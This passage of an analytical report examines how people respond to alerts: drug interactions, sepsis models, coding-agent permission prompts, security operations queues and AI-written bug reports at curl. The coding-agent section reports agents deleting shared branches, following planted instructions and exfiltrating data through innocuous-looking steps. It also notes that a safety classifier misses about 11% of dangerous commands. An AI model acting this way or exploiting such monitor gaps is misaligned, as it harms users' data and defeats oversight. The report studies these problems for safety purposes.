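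A stronger test would follow clinicians who move between teams. If their override rates shifted towards those of their new colleagues while the alerts and patients stayed similar, a norm would be the most likely explanation. The clearest example of such a norm is still a single case, the teenager's antibiotic overdose that PSNet describes.

Software can make dismissing alerts routine even if no one teaches clinicians to do it. Many systems let a prescriber override an alert by choosing a standard reason. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, where physicians overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%). Either response would be sensible if carried out, but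 choosing a reason takes one click and doesn't show that anyone followed through. In the survey *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 55% of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them.

For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including clinicians who receive alerts and staff who approve or build them. One clinician described how itching, a common side effect of opioids, gets recorded as an allergy. An alert then appears with every opioid order, and someone has to state again that the allergy isn't real. Until the record is corrected, each doctor who does this learns that allergy alerts are usually wrong.

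Clinicians had little chance to get such alerts changed. One of the hospital's clinical leads said that users could only report problems in a comment section, where most comments were angry. The interviews also suggest that managers had come to expect overrides. An information systems employee considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. That may be a realistic standard for imprecise alerts, but it signals to staff that overriding four alerts in five is normal.

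The people who approved alerts had their own reasons to tolerate this. One said that colleagues worried that without an interruptive alert they would miss a case or be cited by the Joint Commission. Some also did not trust clinicians to do the right thing without one. Fear of blame encourages hospitals to add alerts, just as fear of liability discourages developers from removing them, and the extra alerts make overriding more routine. About 430 of the people invited to the study did not reply, so the interviewees are a small, self-selected group, and the study can't show how common these attitudes are.

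A team can also ignore alerts without feeling fatigued by them. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that their system's alerts were ineffective, so staff did not rely on them and felt no fatigue. If a survey asked these staff whether alerts tired them, they would report no problem, even though they might not respond to a true alert.

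### Epic's sepsis models

Most drug alerts follow fixed rules, but sepsis warnings increasingly come from machine-learning models that estimate a patient's risk from data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for other illnesses.

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health records software, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The best-known criticism of the model is a 2021 external validation by Wong and others. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). Even staff who answered every alert would have had to notice the other two-thirds of cases without help.

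*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes this partly to alert fatigue, but the percentage alone doesn't establish that. If precision there was also about 12%, staff could have acknowledged every true alert or none of them.

The commentary also reports that the model's success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model was partly detecting signs that doctors were already worried. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is correct but useless, and dismissing it does no harm. Such alerts make r look worse than it is if researchers count dismissals, and better if they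 count any treatment near the time of the alert as a response. The same problem arises with air traffic controllers who separated aircraft before the conflict alert sounded.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

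| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Precision per patient flagged | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

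The new version is clearly better than the original, whose precision was only 7% to 14% at the same hit rate. The new version still performed well when the researchers compared its warnings with when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. In the cases it caught, it typically warned hours before those orders.

Staff would still receive many false alerts. The two middle columns of the table differ so much because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. A patient who stays above the threshold all day and develops sepsis in the evening counts as one correctly flagged patient, but many of that day's alerts come more than 12 hours too early. If nurses receive each alert separately, the precision they experience may be 3% to 5% instead of 13% to 26%. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce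 the load, although precision would stay low.

Even these precision figures may be too high. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, and the alerts were live during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, that response could help the alert count as correct, while an alert for a case that nobody treated would count as a false alarm. The definition of an actionable bedside alarm has the same flaw. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that the effect was small, but the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts.

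The study did not measure how often staff acted on the alerts or whether patients did better. Clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative, and one doubted that an alert had ever led them to a new case. They still thought that alerts for something as serious as sepsis should tolerate false positives. This is consistent with setting a lower alert threshold when a missed case would do great harm, though people who accept the principle may still dismiss the alert in front of them.

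### TREWS and the patients whose alerts got a quick response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, is a machine-learned sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. At clinicians' request, its developers had the system wait for a sign of organ trouble before sending an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) summarises two years of use at five hospitals. The system screened 469,419 hospital visits and sent 31,591 alerts, or about nine per hospital per day. It flagged 82% of sepsis cases, and 38% of the alerts that staff evaluated were confirmed as sepsis.

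Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. Because precision was fairly high, these figures are more informative than the 13% for Epic's model. If 38% of alerts were true, staff must eventually have evaluated at least 71% of the true ones, even if every alert they skipped was true. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 29% within three hours, so the data don't show whether most true alerts got a quick response. They also don't show whether clinicians judged the alerts correctly when they evaluated them.

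TREWS shows that staff can keep responding to alerts even when most are false. It had higher precision and a lighter alert load than many other systems, and its alerts fitted into clinicians' work, so the comparison with Epic's model can't show how much each of these contributed to the response.

The most quoted result about TREWS comes from a study by Adams and colleagues. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality in the study was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* (2025) gives the relative reduction as 18.2%, adds that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner, and attributes both to the system.

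But prompt responses were not assigned at random. Suppose 300 patients have obvious sepsis and a 12% risk of death, and another 300 have a confusing mix of illnesses and a 22% risk. Clinicians respond promptly to 200 of the first group and 100 of the second, and their speed has no effect on survival. Among the patients who got a prompt response, 46 of 300 die, or 15.3%. Among the others, 56 of 300 die, or 18.7%. The 3.3-point gap comes entirely from which patients got a prompt response.

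Other differences between alerts answered promptly and slowly could also make prompt responses look more useful than they are. Slow responses may be more common on understaffed shifts, when all care is worse. A patient who dies within the first hour may never get a response, and so is counted among the slow ones. But clinicians may also hurry to the sickest patients, which would make prompt responses look less useful than they are. Researchers can adjust for how ill patients seem from their records, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and didn't write down.

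A rough calculation suggests that quicker antibiotics would not explain the whole gap. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour of delayed treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. At that rate, a difference of 1.85 hours would change mortality by about 7% in relative terms, less than half of the 18.2%. The rest could come from other prompt care, such as fluids and closer monitoring, or from differences between the patients. The 4% figure is also an association and has similar problems.

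Comparing all patients in places with and without a warning system includes those whose alerts staff ignored, so it avoids selecting patients by how promptly staff responded. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a trial in Thailand that randomised clusters of patients or staff to a machine-learned alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% without it. This is good evidence that the alerts changed what staff did. The trial was one of only three of the review's 11 studies that evaluated more than the model's accuracy.

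*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower where hospitals used sepsis alerts, with a 95% interval of 9% to 29%. Hospitals that introduce an alert often train staff and revise their treatment rules at the same time, so in studies without randomisation the alert may not account for the whole reduction. A system can save lives even when staff act on only a minority of its true warnings, if the alerts take little effort to dismiss and early treatment works well.

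## Approval prompts from AI coding agents

Most approval prompts from AI coding agents appear without any sign of trouble, unlike drug alerts and sepsis warnings, which are often wrong but start from some sign of trouble in a patient's record. A coding agent uses a language model to write software and do related work, such as searching files, installing packages and running tests on the developer's computer. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding program, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

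Before some actions, the harness stops and asks for permission. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The developer sees the proposed command and can approve it, reject it or turn off further prompts of the same kind.

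A command that runs the project's tests can produce the same kind of prompt as one that wipes a database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might attempt something dangerous. The agent may overstep while trying to help, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. In one incident the company logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server.

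Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work. Anthropic built a classifier, an AI model that judges each action in the developer's place, and tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. In a separate test on 52 real actions that had gone too far, it caught about 83%. Even if all of the 40 or so blocks in the first test had been correct, an 83% catch rate would mean that only about 0.5% of the actions were dangerous. The share could be somewhat higher among actions that trigger approval prompts, because harmless steps such as reading a file don't trigger them.

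### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article reported 93%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

Developers may well approve prompts without checking them, but a high approval rate can't show this, because a developer with perfect judgement would also approve nearly every prompt. By the formula for override rates, if no more than 3% of prompts are dangerous, users who reject 3% of prompts could be stopping every dangerous command or none of them.

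Many rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

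The 97% figure also excludes commands that no longer trigger a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users stepping in when something goes wrong instead of checking each step in advance. Stepping in at that point can fix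 a bad design choice, but it is too late to prevent a password leak.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic measured the response probability directly with a seeded test case. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour was being measured. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

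Of the 1,053 commands, the testers rejected 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected. The other cells of the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
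| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The sample is large enough that chance adds little uncertainty to the human result of 13.6%. The 95% interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%. This interval reflects only chance variation in which testers took part, and developers at work might behave differently.

The table also shows that a person would add little as a second check behind the classifier. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, although six catches are too few to estimate how much harder.

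Catch rates also fell as sessions went on. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation or growing distrust of the prompts would produce this pattern. But even early on, before they had much time to tire of the prompts, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts in their own work, or may never have expected a prompt to matter.

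Fatigue might not explain the fall in the catch rate. Anthropic's published account does not show that the researchers randomised the length of sessions or the number of prompts before the dangerous one. Someone who approves everything immediately gets through more prompts than someone who reads them, so the group that saw the dangerous command late may contain more careless testers. For example, careful testers might catch 20% of dangerous commands and careless ones 5%, however many prompts they have seen. If four in five testers in the early group were careful and everyone in the late group was careless, the catch rates would be 17% and 5% without anyone getting tired.

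Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show how much individuals differ. About one tester in seven might catch nearly every such command, or every tester might catch about one in seven. In the first case, an organisation could look for people who reliably catch dangerous commands; individuals differed widely in Manzey's alarm experiments. In the second, it would have to change the prompts.

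### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most prompts. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other apps. This plan gave Anthropic a reason to choose a test that would make manual approval look poor. Still, 13.6% is so low that, even allowing for modest flaws in the test's design, the testers were not a reliable safeguard.

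The study's design could have made people look worse at reviewing commands than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a command that destroyed files would not have hurt them, while stopping to investigate could have slowed down paid work. Approving everything may therefore have been the rational choice. It is also unclear how much they knew about shell commands. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article but as paid developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. However, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

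The 89% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic's article gives no such rate for this experiment, for either the classifier or the testers. The earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4% suggests that the classifier was not blocking everything, but it was measured on an older version and on different work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions.

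Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

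This comparison is observational and much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users choose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, which would put some of the most dangerous work in the manual group. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. If 24 sessions in each mode did serious harm, but the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode.

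Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run without a person's approval. About half of command-line users had rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. Some of the difference between the two modes may therefore come from commands that nobody reviewed in the manual sessions.

### What the prompt asks people to judge

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Tiredness alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap, because users see both in the same product. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the developer usually has an opinion about it. A permission prompt may show a single line of code whose effects depend on files that the developer hasn't opened. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction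 Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that plans and displays of proposed file changes provide the most information, while the one-line command prompts that dominate commercial products provide the least.

The 39% figure shows that many users read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but not that they are good at spotting danger. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong database or does more than necessary, and probably far more than 0.5% of plans have a fault of this kind.

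An experiment offers better evidence that the information in a prompt matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each review 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent had copied the full invoice data into the file. Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs:

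| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

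Everyone reviewed the same number of requests, so alert load can't explain the differences. Fuller information cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but people also rejected a few more safe requests. Most of the gain came from adding facts. Organising them better may have helped further, but this is uncertain with only 20 people in each group.

But fuller prompts take longer to read, and dangerous actions are much rarer in real work than in this experiment. The last design took about 17 seconds longer per request than the first. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that adds 4.7 hours of reading for each dangerous command. Even if each design's catch rate stayed the same when dangerous prompts were this rare, which is optimistic, the last design would prevent one dangerous approval for about every 15 hours of extra reading. Losing a customer database could easily do more harm than losing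 15 hours of work, but the developer has to do the extra reading every day and may never see the benefit.

Some commands would be hard to judge however carefully a developer read them. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an ordinary build command in a project that depends on a malicious software package. The prompt shows only the build command, so a developer who approves it can't see from the prompt that the package's own script will read their private login key. After studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files, the researchers conclude that neither the user nor the agent can reliably predict what a command will do to the filesystem.

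### What developers report about their own habits

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Of the 203 developers in Wu's survey, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the less careful code reviewers. The difference was not statistically significant.

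Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and the 61% counts every developer who often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. A developer who looks closely at deletions but not at web searches may be setting sensible priorities.

Other answers give less reason to trust those priorities. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types. Awareness of the danger evidently didn't make respondents consistently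 careful, but the survey can't show why, and its sample wasn't representative.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting, and another complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

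About three-quarters of the practitioners (76.6%) also said that they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they look harder at unexpected requests. Nurses are similarly selective when they answer alarms for lethal heart rhythms quickly and let others wait. But a nurse already knows the patient and can often tell the type of alarm from its sound or a glance at a screen, whereas a developer has to read a command to find out that it deletes something. A developer who has stopped reading the commands therefore can't pick out the risky ones.

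These self-reports are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result. If nearly half of users read every prompt carefully and recognised danger, the testers should have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful than the survey's respondents, who volunteered without pay to answer questions about permissions. People may also overestimate how careful they are, because nothing usually happens after a careless approval to show them otherwise.

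### Why players of an approval game caught more

In one browser game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and some of the commands are attacks. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of the game. The average player caught about 66% of threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

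Some of that success came from blocking too many commands. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked 45% of the time when shown a routine command that clears out old build files. A developer who blocked safe commands this often at work would soon find the agent useless.

The type of threat also made a large difference. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35% of those that read things the task didn't require, such as stored passwords. They did worst on "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and 64.7% of players approved the command even though the script was displayed in the history just above the prompt.

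About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew they were looking for threats. Unsafe requests were also common in two other experiments, Hossain's and the one in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action.

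| Test | Share of requests that were unsafe | What participants were doing | Unsafe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | Coding, unaware of the test's purpose | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt | 50% | Reviewing requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | Supervising an assistant | 60% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | Looking for threats | 66% |

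The low-prevalence effect gives a rough idea of how much of the gap the rarity of threats could explain. If rarer threats raised the amount of evidence players demanded by as much as rarer targets did in Wolfe's visual searches, their catch rate would fall from 66% to about 30% under the simplest signal detection model. For obviously destructive commands, which may be the fairer comparison with Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" ones, it would fall from 88% to about 59%. Both estimates are well above 13.6%, so rarity probably explains only part of the gap.

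Alertness plausibly explains much of the rest. The players had nothing else to do, and the game froze for a few seconds after a mistake, so they learned at once when they had been careless. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and had no particular reason to expect an attack. The players may also have known more about dangerous commands, since they had chosen to play a game about security and many probably came from a technical news site that had discussed it. None of these studies varied the rarity of threats and the reviewers' alertness separately. Anthropic could do so by warning half of its testers that a dangerous command might appear, while keeping such commands equally rare for everyone.

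Yan's results give another reason to doubt that rarity alone explains why people approve actions they should reject. For a second group of 44 people, an AI model screened the actions first. It allowed 8 harmless ones without a prompt and left the other 10 for people to review, including all 7 that exceeded the request, so the share of prompts that deserved a refusal rose from 39% to 70%. This group rejected 54% of the unauthorised actions, compared with 60% in the group that saw every action. A difference this small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer and more precise prompts made people stricter.

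Some of these approvals may also reflect what people wanted. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both as unauthorised, but most people would probably welcome the phone call. A developer who approves a command that erases the disk has made a much clearer mistake. Of the four experiments, only Anthropic's tested how often people do that while busy with something else.

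## Queues of AI flags in security, policing and software maintenance

Unlike an approval prompt, a flag in a queue doesn't stop anything, so people can leave it unread for hours or indefinitely. Reviewers can fail to act on a true flag in three ways: nobody opens it in time, someone opens it but wrongly decides it is harmless, or someone recognises the problem but doesn't pass it to a person who could act. The response probability is the product of the chances of avoiding each failure in turn. If reviewers open 80% of true flags in time, recognise 90% of those and escalate half of the ones they recognise, they act on 36% (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5).

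Alarm fatigue can cause the first two failures. It does not explain a failure to escalate well, because a reviewer who has recognised a true case has already noticed the flag and believed it. A referral rule or a manager's decision is a more likely cause. In the example, sending reviewers fewer and better flags could raise the response probability from 36% to at most 50%, because half of the recognised cases would still not be escalated.

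### Nearly 14,000 alerts a day for nine people

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for break-ins. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. By the end of 2020, software handled 45% of the centre's alerts by itself, for example by blocking the sender. The remaining alerts, about 13,800 a day, went to a team of nine. Even if all nine had done nothing else for eight hours every day, they would have had about 19 seconds per alert, so they can't have investigated each one.

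Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack that the software blocked | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks. One attack produced 1,101 of them, and an analyst could catch it by noticing any one of those alerts. The other two attacks produced 12 alerts and one alert. The precision of individual alerts is therefore a poor measure of how hard each attack was to catch.

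The centre's investigators documented 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. They found seven through alerts. The other four set off no relevant alert, and the centre learned of them from users or other sources. Although the staff found every documented attack for which they had a relevant alert, their true response probability could be below 100%, because the list contains only attacks that someone discovered. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 3.4 million unexplained alerts could include attacks that the team missed.

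One of the seven was unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, which set off a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. The centre had written new rules to detect mining after an earlier case set off no alert. The three attacks that the researchers could examine in most detail all involved unusual types or combinations of alerts for the affected machine. Analysts may therefore respond to the precision of a particular type of alert, which can be high even when almost everything else in the queue is noise.

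Even when the centre did respond, it could take hours. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a server through a database account with no password. The first alert came after the break-in, at 3:44 in the morning, and an analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server at 7:11. In the centre's records since 2002, attacks began more often outside working hours, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. This suggests that thin staffing at night caused much of the delay, because distrust of alerts would not by itself make analysts slower at night.

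### What analysts mean by a false positive

Security staff often complain that nearly all their alerts are false. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres. The 99% in the title is the estimate of one lead analyst, who added that the team still had to look at every alert. Survey respondents' figures varied widely, from one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated to 50 in every 200.

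Many of the alerts that analysts called false positives had correctly detected what they were designed to detect. Analysts call these benign triggers. One interviewee's customer sold drop tables, a kind of folding table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. Other alarms correctly reported outdated software that a company had decided to keep. A detector can't screen out such cases without information about the organisation's business, and staff often don't record that information. At the Illinois centre, Yang's team needed two analysts and a lot of manual work to identify the half of the alerts that were harmless.

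This distinction may explain a conflict in the research. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study by Kokulu and others in which analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem. Analysts who think of benign triggers as noise rather than system errors could say this and still spend most of their day on alerts that need no action.

Once analysts open an alert, they seem to judge it fairly well. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports that 12 employees correctly classified 83% of the real alarms they were shown from their own centre, but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. The researchers handed them the alarms, as Roden did in the laboratory, so the study can't show how many true alarms would have stayed unopened in the queue. The 83% also combines true and false alarms, so if 83% of the alarms had been false, someone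 who dismissed every one would have scored the same.

In the best-known failure in this field, a detection tool at Target, an American retailer, flagged malware in 2013 that was there to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action, according to Alahmadi and colleagues. A column in SC Media blames the large number of false positives, while Alahmadi and colleagues say only that the team might have been sceptical of the alarm. The escalation became a flag in the Minneapolis team's queue and could fail in the same ways as the original alarm. The staff could have left it unread, or read it and disbelieved it.

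### AI-written bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Outsiders who think they have found a security flaw in it send a report, and volunteers and staff decide whether the flaw is real. Stenberg (2026), the lead developer, lists seven people on the security team.

curl used to pay rewards for confirmed flaws. During 2025, people sent in a growing number of worthless reports written with AI. Stenberg added a question about AI use to the form, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to the Linux news site LWN. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and shaming them in public helped only somewhat. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

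The junk reports soon disappeared, but the workload kept growing. By April, the team was again confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same as in 2024, before the wave of AI reports (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). That is nearly twice the precision of System A. By late May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). On one Thursday that month, 18 reports arrived in 24 hours, as many as the team would have received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg, 2026, mailing-list post *Daniel's week*).

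Precision was about the same as in 2024, but the load was more than four times as heavy. Stenberg described the maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit even though good reports had returned, which suggests that distrust was not the main problem. Accurate reports can take more work than false ones because each confirmed flaw needs a repair and a public advisory. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, well above the 50 or so that Stenberg had predicted in April.

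Ending the rewards probably discouraged some people from sending junk, but it can't fully explain the better reports. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Better AI tools are a likely common cause.

Counting flags is a poor way to compare the workloads of two teams unless their flags take about the same time to judge. The team of seven gets one report a day and each analyst in Illinois gets 1,500 alerts, but a report can take hours to assess, while an analyst may dismiss a familiar type of network alert at a glance.

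To share the work, since 26 October 2026 curl has asked people to report minor flaws in a public tracker, where anyone can help assess them. Only flaws that seem serious still go through the private channel. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains how outsiders can challenge the team's verdicts.

Two AI scans of curl's code show how much precision depends on what counts as a true finding. The first used Anthropic's Mythos model in May, and the second came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner service in November. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the curl team's verdicts on the second.

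| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

In November, 11% of the flags identified vulnerabilities, but 91% identified a real fault of some kind. The scanner was good at finding faults but greatly overstated how many threatened security. One flag recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

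The confirmation rate in November was also low partly because the curl team had become stricter. As reports piled up, the team raised its requirements for calling something a minor vulnerability, because many AI-generated reports described sequences of events that would almost never occur in real use. This policy is reasonable, but it means measured precision can depend on the reviewers' load. If an overloaded team rejects more borderline flags, the detector appears to get worse even when it hasn't changed.

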